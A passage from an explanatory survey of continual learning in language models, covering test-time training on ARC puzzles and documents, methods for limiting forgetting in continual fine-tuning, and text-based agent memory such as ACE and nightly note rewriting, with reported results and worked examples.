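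Saving the changed weights between sessions would have the same problem as saving a Titans memory. The outer loop has prepared them for at most 128 updates, the number in a text of 128,000 tokens, and a year of daily use would require many thousands. The unchanging second block should protect some of the model's general knowledge, but nothing prevents later updates from overwriting what the model learned in earlier sessions.

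Some older work on dynamic evaluation came closer to testing lasting learning. *Mind the Gap* (2021) updated a Transformer on each test document and carried the new weights forward to the next, through test sets covering two years. Tandon and colleagues cite a robot-control experiment in which test-time training helped much more when the researchers stopped resetting the weights.

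## Changing the weights for one problem or one document

TTT-E2E and In-Place TTT update a model continuously as it reads. Other methods fine-tune a finished model on a single item, such as a puzzle or a short article, before it answers. Researchers also call this test-time training, but it works like ordinary fine-tuning and uses no special memory layers.

### An adapter for each puzzle

Early tests of this approach used ARC, the visual puzzles that also appeared in the sleep experiments. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) built a small training set from each puzzle's pairs.

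Suppose a puzzle has three pairs. Hiding each pair in turn gives three practice puzzles, in which the model predicts the hidden pair from the other two. Rotating and flipping the grids, swapping colours and reordering the pairs gives many more, and the researchers used up to 250 per puzzle. They froze the model's own weights and trained an adapter, which adds a pair of thin matrices to each of several large ones. The model then answered rotated and flipped versions of the real question, and a vote among the results chose the two answers that ARC allows. For the next puzzle, they dropped the adapter and started again from the original weights.

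On the 400 puzzles of the public evaluation set, an 8-billion-weight Llama model's score rose from 18.3 to 47.1 percent. The researchers had already fine-tuned it on synthetic ARC-style puzzles, so even the lower score came from a specialised model. The gain also seems to include the benefit of voting. In a smaller test on 80 puzzles, a 1-billion-weight model solved 5 without test-time training and 29 with it. The paper prints these figures as percentages in one place, but they appear to be counts. The model solved 16 fewer puzzles without the rotations and other variants, and 11 fewer when trained on single pairs instead of practice puzzles.

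Akyürek's team combined their method with a system that solves puzzles by writing programs and scored 61.9 percent, about the same as an average person's 60.2 percent. The combined system scored only 47.5 percent on the ARC organisers' hidden puzzles. The team suggests that the hidden puzzles differ more from the training data, and concedes that Llama may have seen the public ones. Training and answering took about seven minutes per puzzle on one high-end chip.

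Test-time fine-tuning was already in use in 2023, when it helped its inventors win an ARC contest, according to *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025). *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that entries that trained on the test puzzles raised scores from roughly 20–30 percent to more than 40 percent. The organisers' report, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), predicted that test-time training would become the main way to improve language models on tasks outside their original training.

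### How fixed models caught up

That prediction soon looked doubtful. On 20 December 2024, François Chollet, who created ARC, announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7 percent on the semi-private puzzles, where Akyürek's team had scored 47.5. With 172 times as much computation, o3 scored 87.5, according to the announcement, quoted in Willison (2024). In July 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest, reported a score of 97.5 percent for Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026). By November 2026, the foundation's score table listed GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and several Gemini 4 models at 98.5 percent. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

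As far as outsiders can tell, none of these models trains on each puzzle before answering. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes a clearer case, an ensemble whose designer prompted three frontier models to write programs, ran the programs to check them, and had other models rank the candidates. The ensemble scored 94.5 percent at $11.40 per puzzle without training on the puzzles. Solving ARC-AGI-1, as the original benchmark is now called, evidently doesn't require weight updates. Most likely the adapter made up for a weakness of small models, and larger models that reason at length can work out the rule within the context window.

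It is harder to say how much of the learning moved to an earlier stage. OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public training puzzles, and *ARC Prize 2025* warns that frontier scores still depend on how well a model's training covers the relevant knowledge. A developer who trains on enough similar puzzles may leave little for the model to learn at test time. Scores on the newer versions make this less convincing as a full explanation, although developers can prepare for those benchmarks too. In the same table, GPT-6.2 scores 95.8 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2 and 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to discover the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them.

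Small models may still benefit from per-puzzle training, and *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (October 2026) compares training budgets for it. The rise of models with fixed weights also partly supports Amodei's argument, since scale and better reasoning solved a problem that had seemed to need a different method. But an ARC puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, so the solver doesn't have to remember earlier puzzles. Near-perfect scores are therefore very weak evidence about whether lasting learning is possible without weight updates.

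### A model that writes its own lessons

SEAL, which the dreaming stage of the sleep framework builds on, is meant to make a lasting change to the model's weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) compare it to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam because the new version is easier to learn from. Several of them had also worked on the ARC adapters.

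The inner loop handles one passage. The model reads the passage and writes a "self-edit", here a list of statements that follow from it. If the passage says that a bridge opened in 1932, two years after the ferry closed, the list might include "The ferry closed in 1930" and "For two years there was neither a ferry nor a bridge". Fine-tuning an adapter on these statements changes the weights from θ to θ′. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

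The outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five. The outer loop fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each self-edit three times with different random seeds, averages the scores on the questions, and keeps the best self-edit for each passage. It then fine-tunes the model to produce self-edits like the 50 it kept. Zweiger and colleagues ran two such rounds, after finding more standard reinforcement-learning methods unstable. One round takes 750 fine-tuning runs, or about six hours on two high-end chips. Once the outer loop has finished, the model can write a self-edit for a new passage without any questions to guide it.

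They tested a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on SQuAD, the source of the Wikipedia questions that the sleep paper later used. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column shows the results after training on 200 passages together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own list, no outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
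| Passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Fine-tuning a model on the raw passage barely helps. Restating the content in several ways accounts for about half of SEAL's gain with one passage and about three quarters with 200, and the outer loop adds the rest. SEAL's lead over the lists written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, is within the margin of error for one passage but more convincing for 200.

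Still, even the best score is below 50 percent on an easy test. Zweiger and colleagues chose SQuAD because the model handles such passages well when they are in its prompt. A provider that only wanted correct answers would do better to save the text and include it in the prompt again.

SEAL's other experiment used ARC and a Llama model with 1 billion weights. The self-edit was a set of choices about how to train, such as which grid variants to include, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. With in-context learning alone, the model solved none of the test puzzles. Training with self-edits succeeded in 20 percent of attempts before the outer loop and 72.5 percent after it. But the test was as small as the one in the sleep paper's later version, and it used only puzzles that the model could solve with good settings. The result shows that a model can learn to choose reasonable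 training settings, though the settings that Akyürek and colleagues had chosen by hand did better, scoring 100 percent. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, while SEAL allows only training data and a few settings.

### Eight edits in a row

The question-answering scores above come from a model that learned one passage, or 200 in a single training run. In use, documents would arrive one after another. Zweiger and colleagues simulated this with a stream of eight passages. The model wrote a self-edit for each passage and trained on it. After every update, they tested the model on all the passages it had seen so far.

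Accuracy on the earlier passages fell gradually as the edits accumulated. It never collapsed completely, and SEAL has no mechanism to protect old knowledge, so the remedies developed for continual fine-tuning might help. But eight passages is a short sequence, since a person might give a model that many documents in a morning.

When SEAL trained on all 200 passages together, it scored only 3.2 points lower than when it learned each one separately. An adapter of the same size could therefore hold far more than eight passages. The model probably forgets in the stream mainly because it trains on each new passage without the old ones, as the toy network with two weights did. The comparison is rough because the two experiments trained for different numbers of passes, but it gives some reason to doubt the sleep paper's claim that models forget because they run out of room.

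SEAL also needs a test for every passage in the outer loop, and scoring one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires training and testing a model. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. This would let it practise on documents that don't come with tests, but how well it learned would depend on whether its questions covered the right things.

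### Reinforcement learning on one open problem

SEAL learns facts that somebody has already written down. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), with Yu Sun again among the leaders, tried to find solutions better than any known one. Their method, TTT-Discover, applies to problems where a computer can give each proposed solution a numerical score, such as the speed of a program.

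They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and trained an adapter for 50 steps on each problem. At each step, the computer chooses up to eight earlier solutions as starting points. It favours those that led to high scores but also tries some it has rarely used. The model writes 64 new attempts from each, and the computer runs and scores all 512. It stores the results for later steps, then adjusts the adapter to make attempts like the best ones more likely. A full run takes 25,600 attempts and costs about $500.

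Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

J = log E[exp(βR)]

where R is the score of an attempt, E is the average over attempts, and a larger β gives more influence to the best ones. Suppose three attempts score 1, 2 and 3. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares them with the average, so it discourages the first, ignores the second and encourages the third, with weights of −1, 0 and +1. With β = 2, the weights are −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, which means that a middling attempt counts as a failure too. The method adjusts β as it goes, because a large value makes early training unstable and a small one makes late improvements too faint to learn from.

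Yuksekgonul and colleagues report every problem they tried, including the failures.

| Problem | Better if | Best earlier result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap | lower | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.50314 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.9610 | 0.9591 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square | higher | 2.635983 | 2.635983 |
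| TriMul chip program, microseconds | lower | 1,371 | 1,161 |
| MLA-Decode chip program, microseconds | lower | 1,654 | 1,669 |
| Fishing-net programming contest | higher | 566,997 | 567,062 |
| Production-planning contest | higher | 848,373,282 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data | higher | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The Erdős problem, from 1955, is about how evenly one can spread the differences between two halves of a list of whole numbers. TTT-Discover set records on six of the nine problems, which is fewer than the paper's "almost all" suggests, and some of the margins are tiny. In the fishing-net contest, it started from a program that would already have come fifth. For single-cell data, an evolutionary search with the same model and number of attempts scored 0.70, and a biologist who reviewed the result said that better benchmark scores may not lead to new biological insight.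 The TriMul program is more impressive because it beat the best human entry on all four types of chip, even though training used timings from only one.

An experiment on TriMul shows how much the weight updates contributed. The table gives the fastest running time in microseconds. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

| | Every attempt from scratch | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
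|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Weights trained on the problem | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Building on earlier solutions helped more than training did, and training barely helped without it. With it, training cut the time by another 42 percent, from 2,061 to 1,203, enough to beat the human record. Training for the average score instead reached only 1,986, so the unusual objective mattered a great deal. These appear to be single runs of a method with a lot of randomness, but the gap is large. On this problem, the same model did much better when its weights could change, though a stronger model with fixed weights might catch up, as happened on ARC.

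The method also learns slowly by human standards, since it writes 25,600 versions of a program, far more than any engineer would. Its designers say it cannot yet handle problems with only a right-or-wrong score or with no automatic check at all, which rules out work like the video editor's. A follow-up, *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), lowers the cost by training only a small model that suggests changes, while a larger model whose weights stay fixed writes the full solutions.

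### What remains afterwards

SEAL is the only one of the three methods designed to leave a lasting change in the model, but that change faded over the stream of eight passages. Akyürek and colleagues discarded each adapter after its ARC puzzle because the model solved seven fewer puzzles when they trained one shared adapter on all 80. They suspect that the puzzles interfered with one another because they look alike, which made it hard for the model to tell which rule applied.

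They found the opposite on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 reasoning tasks with instructions in plain language. Separate adapters raised accuracy from 50.5 to 57.8 percent, and a shared adapter raised it further. For example, practice on logic puzzles with five objects also helped with puzzles about three. Office work probably resembles these tasks more than ARC, since people usually explain what they want, so pooling what a model learns from different jobs could help. But the shared adapter trained on all the tasks at once. If the tasks had come one at a time, it might have forgotten the early ones, as SEAL did.

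TTT-Discover returns only the best solution it found. Anyone can use that solution, and a later model could read it and build on it. Whatever the model learned about writing fast programs stays in the adapter, which is not used again. Yuksekgonul and colleagues do not report testing whether the trained model had become better at related problems. But they cite an earlier experiment in which training on one mathematics problem improved a model's performance on others from the same collection, so some of these adapters might be worth keeping.

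## Continual fine-tuning: how much is forgotten, and what reduces it

SEAL began to lose earlier passages within eight updates. Researchers study what causes such losses and how to limit them in continual fine-tuning, which trains a finished model on one new task or set of facts after another.

### Scores before and after

The basic measurement is to test a model on old tasks, train it on something new, and test it again. For T tasks in a row, let a(j, t) be the score on task t once the model has finished training on task j. Hossen, Siddika and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, use two averages:

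final score = (1/T) Σ a(T, t)

forgetting = (1/T) Σ max(a(t, t) − a(T, t), 0)

Suppose a model learns three tasks. On the first, it scores 80 right after learning the task and 70 at the end. On the second, its score rises from 60 to 65. On the last, it scores 90. Its average final score is 75, and its forgetting is 10/3, or 3.3 points. The improvement on the second task doesn't reduce the forgetting, because the formula counts gains as zero. The last task adds nothing because the model has had no time to forget it.

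These averages cover only the tasks in the sequence. A model can also lose abilities from its original training, so researchers run general benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, programming and following instructions. A fall in those scores may overstate the loss, because a model fine-tuned on multiple-choice chemistry questions might answer a history question correctly but in the wrong format.

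Because a model can forget less by learning less, the fairest way to compare methods is to train many models with different settings and measure how much each method forgets at the same score on the new task.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers that somebody else wrote. Reinforcement learning (RL) is on-policy, meaning the model trains on its own answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two by training dozens of versions of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, each on one new skill (mathematics, chemistry questions or calling software tools). When RL and supervised models scored the same on the new skill, the RL models had kept nearly all of their performance on general benchmarks, while the supervised models had lost a good deal, most of all after training on mathematics.

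Format does not seem to explain the difference. When the trained models read random Wikipedia paragraphs, the RL model's internal representations were closer to the original model's than the supervised model's were. They scored 0.94 and 0.56 respectively, on a scale where 1 means identical.

They then looked for something that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best predictor was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

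KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y))

P gives the original model's probability for each possible output y, and Q gives the trained model's. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. Suppose a question has two correct answers, "0.5" and "one half", and the original model gives the first 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent. If training shifts this to 60 and 40, the divergence is 0.8 log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. If the training data always has "one half" and the model ends up at 10 and 90, the divergence is about 1.36. The larger shift didn't improve accuracy, because the model was already right every time. RL would not have rewarded the shift, because both answers earn the reward.

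To test the idea thoroughly, the researchers built a toy version with the same feature. A small network had to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so an image of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They measured forgetting on a second task, recognising pictures of clothing. The divergence on the digit task accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting across both training methods, while measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for 34 to 58 percent. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71 percent.

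Two further experiments make a causal reading more plausible. In the toy task, a network given supervised training on the correct labels closest to the original network's outputs forgot even less than one trained with RL. On the chemistry questions, a model trained only on its own correct answers forgot about as little as one trained with full RL. Training on right and wrong answers that the model had not produced gave results like those of supervised fine-tuning. So the benefit seems to come from training on the model's own output, and learning from mistakes is not essential.

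There is a simple reason why this should keep a model close to where it started. If one takes a model's answers and throws away the wrong ones, the rest keep their relative proportions. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among all distributions that are always right, this one is nearest to the original. (Their proof swaps P and Q in the formula. That version predicted forgetting almost as well, at 93 percent.)

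It is less clear why the divergence on a new task should indicate damage to old ones, and they say they have no mechanism to explain it. Hossen and colleagues prove a firmer result about the divergence on the old task's own prompts. If scores run from 0 to 1, the expected score cannot change by more than √(KL/2), where KL is that divergence, so a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most 0.1. The divergence on the new task is only a proxy for the divergence on the old one. It should work well when both tasks are about equally sensitive to the same weight changes, which nobody can know in advance.

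Each of these models learned only one new skill, so the evidence covers a single step of continual learning, which would require many. Larger models also showed the trade-off, which appeared at 3, 7 and 14 billion weights after supervised fine-tuning on chemistry.

### Self-distillation from demonstrations

RL needs a reward for each answer, which is often unavailable. For work like the video editor's, there may instead be plenty of good examples by an expert. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, turn such examples into on-policy training by using one model in two roles:

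1. The student sees only the question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher sees the question together with an expert's answer. It computes how likely it would have been to choose each possible token at every point in the student's answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher is the same model, but its weights are a running average of the student's and so lag slightly behind. Its only advantage is that its context includes the expert's answer, so the method in effect moves in-context learning into the weights. On the tool-calling task, the original model solved 42 percent of the examples on its own and 100 percent with a demonstration. The demonstration also shifted the model's outputs less than supervised fine-tuning did, with a divergence from its usual outputs of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

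The table shows results for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights that learned each skill separately. Before this training, it averaged 65.5 on six general benchmarks.

| New skill | Score before | After supervised fine-tuning | After self-distillation | General benchmarks, supervised | General benchmarks, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
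| Tool calling | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

Self-distillation learned more and lost far less. Its averages do hide some damage, however. After chemistry, the score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8, while gains in programming and common sense made up for most of the loss. (Supervised fine-tuning cut the same score to 35.3.)

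One model also learned all three skills in turn. With self-distillation, it kept each skill while learning the next. With supervised fine-tuning, each skill faded as soon as training on the next began. Of the experiments on continual fine-tuning, this is the closest to what Patel wants, because the model learned skills in sequence, in its weights, without retraining on old data. But it learned only three skills, each in a single block, with an expert's answer to every training question. Shenfeld and colleagues leave for future work the problem of learning from flawed examples or from conversations with users.

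The method also depends on how well a model learns in context. On chemistry, it scored lower than supervised fine-tuning with a model of 3 billion weights, but four points higher at 7 billion and seven points higher at 14 billion. This trend is encouraging for much larger models, but nobody has published a test on them. The method could not easily teach a model a very different way of responding, such as reasoning at length before answering. Training took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long.

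The model learned new facts nearly as well as it learned skills. The researchers took Wikipedia articles about natural disasters of 2025, which the model had never seen, and turned them into a set of questions and answers about five times as long as the articles. After self-distillation, the model answered 89 percent of test questions with every detail correct, compared with 80 percent after supervised fine-tuning. The original model scored 91 percent when given the right article in its context.

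Two other papers proposed much the same algorithm in the same month. Theorists have since begun to examine it. *Learning without Overwriting* (October 2026) compares self-distillation with supervised fine-tuning when a model learns reasoning tasks in sequence.

### Changing only a few memory slots

On-policy training limits how far a model's outputs move, but any weight may still change. Another approach is to keep new knowledge out of the weights that old knowledge uses. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) give some support for this approach in *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned separate copies of a 3-billion-weight Llama model to summarise text and to complete code, and found that the weights that mattered most were mostly different for the two tasks. When one model learned both tasks one after the other, the two sets of weights overlapped much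 more. They conclude that the second task probably overwrote weights the first one needed, although some of the overlap could also be useful sharing.

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a model with an unusual layer that makes such separation easier. The layer replaces one feed-forward block with a table of a million memory slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, the layer does four lookups with different queries, each finding the 32 slots whose keys match best, and combines their values. Ordinary training fills the table, and each token uses only a tiny part of it.

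Training every slot that a new fact touches would still cause forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The researchers therefore rank the slots with a formula that search engines use to find a document's distinctive words. For slot i, the score is

(share of this batch's lookups that go to i) × log((B + 1)/(Bᵢ + 1))

where B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text and Bᵢ is how many of them use the slot. Suppose two slots each receive 1 percent of the lookups for a new fact. With B = 1,000, a slot that 900 of the ordinary batches use scores about 0.001, and one that only four of them use scores 0.053. Training changes the values of the top-ranked slots and leaves everything else in the model alone.

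In the main experiment, a model with 1.3 billion weights learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, with a batch of paraphrases for each. It changed at most 500 slots per fact. Afterward, its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate question set, had fallen by 11 percent, compared with 71 percent for a model trained through an adapter and 89 percent for full fine-tuning. All three had learned the new facts about equally well. Training on a second stream, of 1,824 short chunks of Wikipedia text, produced similar results.

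The method makes no assumption about where one task ends and the next begins, which suits real use better than dividing training into separate tasks. But the percentages are relative falls from a low base. Comparison models that had barely changed in training scored about 0.14 out of 1 on NaturalQuestions, so an 11 percent fall is only about 0.015. The table will also fill up. If each fact used 500 of the million slots, some facts would have to share slots after the first 2,000. The real limit could be well above that, because a fact often needs far fewer slots (25 were enough in two of the published examples) and sharing a slot does not necessarily destroy what it holds.

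### Rehearsing with self-written text

The oldest remedy is to mix old data into the new training. Lin and colleagues object that the pile of old data grows with experience, and outsiders rarely have a model's original training data anyway. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, avoid both problems by having the model write the old data itself. They freeze a copy of the model, let it generate text, and train the model on

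L = L(new) + λ L(replay)

The first term is the usual error on the new material. The second, weighted by λ, is the KL divergence on the generated text between the frozen copy and the model being trained.

A tiny model with 2 million weights learned four tasks in order: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting them, and adding with only the last three digits kept. With ordinary training, it completely forgot each task while learning later ones, but replay prevented this forgetting entirely. The researchers also taught a Llama model with 1 billion weights to write Verilog, a language for designing chips. Given only the start-of-text marker, a frozen copy of the model generated text such as the start of a medical paper or a discussion of Cinderella. Rehearsing on this text almost eliminated the loss on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge.

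In the Verilog test, next-token training on another model's public data made forgetting worse than no replay at all, while the KL penalty on the same data worked well. This is probably because next-token training makes the model learn the substitute text, whereas the penalty only trains it to keep behaving as before. In a separate test with 205 million weights, an adapter learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more, so training only a small number of weights does not by itself protect against forgetting.

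Replay fails when the model has no spare capacity. A model with 6 million weights that had trained on 17,000 tokens of English per weight could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English, while a model trained on 20 tokens per weight could learn it without loss. This is better evidence than the sleep paper offered for its claim that models forget because they run out of capacity, but it applies to models close to saturation. Developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, so the limit could matter for models that run on a phone.

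Rehearsal can cover only what the copy still retains and happens to generate, so rare knowledge will seldom appear. Over many rounds, each copy would also learn from an earlier copy's imperfect text. Four toy tasks are too few to show whether these limits matter.

### A separate add-on for each kind of task

CRAFT freezes the whole model and trains small add-ons that edit its hidden state h, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. An add-on replaces h with

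h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R selects a few of the thousands of directions in h. The add-on replaces the state's values along those directions with Wh + b and leaves the rest unchanged. It does this only for the first and last few tokens of the prompt.

When a new task arrives, Hossen and colleagues briefly train a trial add-on and check how it would change the model's outputs on stored prompts from earlier tasks. If the outputs are similar enough to those of an existing add-on, they assign the task to that add-on, and otherwise they create a new one. To add a task to an existing add-on, they train it under a KL penalty that keeps it close to the add-on's current behaviour. They then merge the result into the add-on with weight c/(c + k), where k is the divergence that remains after training and c is 0.6. A task with k = 0.6 therefore gets half the weight, and one with k = 5.4 gets a tenth. Each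 task also has a small private component that training on later tasks does not change.

The table shows results for a Llama model with 1 billion weights, using the two averages defined at the start of the section. TreeLoRA, an earlier method that groups adapters for similar tasks, was the strongest rival.

| Method | Final score, 8 tasks | Forgetting, 8 tasks | Final score, 15 tasks | Forgetting, 15 tasks |
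|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter, trained on each task in turn | 29.7 | 17.0 | 40.7 | 15.7 |
| TreeLoRA | 36.1 | 7.4 | 45.7 | 6.4 |
| CRAFT | 39.5 | 2.4 | 47.6 | 4.3 |

A Llama model with 7 billion weights still forgot less over eight tasks when trained with CRAFT than with TreeLoRA (2.3 points against 3.5), but the two methods' final scores were practically equal.

Giving each task its own add-on guarantees zero forgetting, as happened on three mathematics and reasoning tasks. Cases where tasks share an add-on are more interesting, since people get better at one thing partly by learning another. There are signs of this in the 15-task run, where the score on one classification task rose from 51 to 56 after a related task joined its add-on. But that run also had more forgetting, which the researchers attribute to 11 of the tasks having joined an existing add-on.

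The method relies on clearly separated tasks. Training requires labelled examples of each task and knowledge of when a new one begins. In use, the method identifies the current task by pooling several prompts that all come from it. An assistant would not get such a batch from a user who moves from a contract to a holiday plan to a bug report.

### Can the methods work together?

Some methods already combine separate weights with KL divergence or distillation to some extent. CRAFT uses both separation and a KL penalty, and its experiments show that each reduces forgetting. With a single add-on shared by all eight tasks, forgetting was 33.1 points. Adding the penalty reduced it to 12.8, and sorting the tasks into several add-ons reduced it to 2.4. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory slots to models that have already been trained and tests KL divergence as a way to choose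 which slots to change. It reports that this improves retention when the new material gives only a weak signal. The sleep framework also pairs on-policy distillation with new weights.

Self-distillation and self-generated replay seem likely to work well together, because self-distillation limits changes on new prompts and replay limits changes in everything else the model might write. Short tests could not easily show whether combining them is better than using either alone, because self-distillation lost at most one point on average for each skill, which leaves little for replay to recover. A loss of that size would matter if it recurred with each of fifty skills, but the published sequences are much shorter than that, except for streams of facts.

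| Method | Longest sequence | Weights in the model | Task boundaries | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 1 skill | 3 billion | not needed | a reward for each answer |
| Self-distillation | 3 skills | 7 billion | not needed, but skills came in blocks | an expert's answer to each question |
| Sparse memory | 1,000 facts or 1,824 chunks of text | 1.3 billion | not needed | text, reworded many times |
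| Self-generated replay | 4 toy tasks | 2 million | used to decide when to freeze a copy | ordinary training text |
| Separate add-ons | 15 tasks | 1 billion | needed | labelled examples |

None of these experiments shows a model learning a long sequence of things without forgetting. The three-skill run came closest to learning without forgetting, and the stream of facts came closest to a long sequence, but the model that learned the facts lost some older knowledge. In CRAFT, the points lost across all tasks added up to about 19 after eight tasks and 65 after fifteen. The longer run used a tenth as many examples per task, so the totals are not strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that forgetting levels off.

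Longer sequences of tasks may also cause loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning new tasks. Marek and colleagues name this as a risk that their own tests were too short to reveal.

Lin and colleagues concede that looking up saved text is the natural solution today for the facts they taught their model. They want lasting weight changes mainly for skills such as programming, where it is hard to say which stored document to look up.

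## Text memory with fixed weights, and tests of learning over time

If saved text could give a model skills as well as facts, developers would have much less need to change its weights. Most AI products that seem to learn from experience already rely on notes that the model writes in one session and reads in a later one.

### What the notes contain

ChatGPT and Claude can condense a user's past conversations into a short profile and add it to the context window when a new conversation begins. Coding agents also read files of standing instructions at the start of each session. When a session gets too long for the context window, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex summarise the earlier part and continue from the summary, a process called compaction.

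All of this memory is plain text that records things like a user's job, a project's naming rules or unfinished tasks. People can read, correct or delete it, which is much harder with a fact spread through billions of weights.

### Agentic Context Engineering

Notes of this kind can get worse with revision. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, followed an agent that rewrote all its notes at every step. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. At the next step the model cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent scored without notes. The researchers call this context collapse.

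Their own method, ACE, never rewrites the whole text. It keeps a list of separate items, each holding one strategy, fact or common mistake, along with counters for how often the item has helped or harmed. One model plays three roles:

1. As the Generator, it attempts a task and marks which items were useful or misleading.
2. As the Reflector, it reads the record of the attempt and works out what went right or wrong.
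3. As the Curator, it turns these lessons into a few new or corrected items.

An ordinary program then adds the items to the list and removes near-duplicates. For example, if an agent totals a user's spending from only the first page of transactions, the Reflector finds the cause of the error, and the Curator writes an item about fetching every page. The other items stay unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues tested ACE with DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, on AppWorld, where agents do errands in simulated apps such as email. In the main experiment, the agent wrote notes while doing training tasks, then used the notes on new tasks.

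| Method | Correct answers available while learning | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | – | 42.4 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | yes | 46.0 |
| GEPA, which improves a prompt by trial and error | yes | 46.4 |
| ACE | yes | 59.4 |
| ACE | no | 57.2 |

ACE did almost as well when it wasn't given the correct answers, because the agent could see that something had gone wrong when a program crashed. Most of the gain came from the itemised notes. A version with no Reflector and only one pass over the training tasks still scored 55.1.

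In another experiment, the agent learned from the test tasks as they arrived. It scored 59.5 when it started with notes from the training tasks, compared with 51.9 for Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier note-taking method. When it started with no notes, it scored 56.1, which cut its lead from 7.6 points to 4.2.

ACE is less reliable when nothing in the task reveals mistakes. In one finance test, the model had to label terms in company filings as they arrived. Its accuracy rose from 70.7 to 76.7 percent when it was shown the correct label after each attempt, but fell to 67.3 percent when it wasn't, probably because it stored some of its errors as lessons. On a second finance test, which involved calculations, accuracy rose from 67.5 to 78.5 percent even without the answers. Patel's video editor is in a similar position to the labelling model, since she gets no error message when she picks a dull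 clip.

Long notes are cheaper to reread when the provider stores the model's calculations for text that stays the same. In a test with GPT-5.1, this reduced the bill for input text by 83 percent. ACE also learned faster than GEPA, which took more than five times as long on AppWorld. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) has the model revise both its notes and its method of taking them, and reports learning 13.6 times faster than ACE.

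### Rewriting notes overnight

The sleep framework consolidates recent learning in the weights, but an agent can do something similar with text. In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated days of conversation, each 130,000 tokens long. Every night the model read the day's transcript and edited its notes. By the tenth night the notes could grow to 117,000 tokens, about 9 percent of the length of the ten days of conversation.

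After the last night, the agent answered 76 percent of questions about the conversations correctly. An agent that kept only the most recent messages that fit in the same space answered 14 percent correctly. This baseline is weak because it could not search older messages, but the comparison does show how much the rewriting preserved.

Zou also tested whether the agent could apply what it had learned. In one history, the user only ever has about 15 minutes at a time, but reveals this only through passing remarks, such as having to leave a plant half repotted. An agent that has understood this should split a later, unrelated job into short steps. With nightly rewriting, the agent acted on 53 percent of such facts in tasks unlike the original conversations, compared with 8 percent without it. Each history had only 12 facts and the results varied a lot, but the notes clearly helped the agent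 do more than look up stored answers.

The experiment mainly tested a theory that dreams help the brain generalise by distorting memories, but distorting the transcripts before each rewrite did not help. When Zou changed details in 40 percent of the messages to plausible wrong ones, recall fell to 60 percent. The agent often stored the wrong detail even when another message contained the right one. An agent that misunderstands something could presumably store its own mistake in the same way and reread it every morning.

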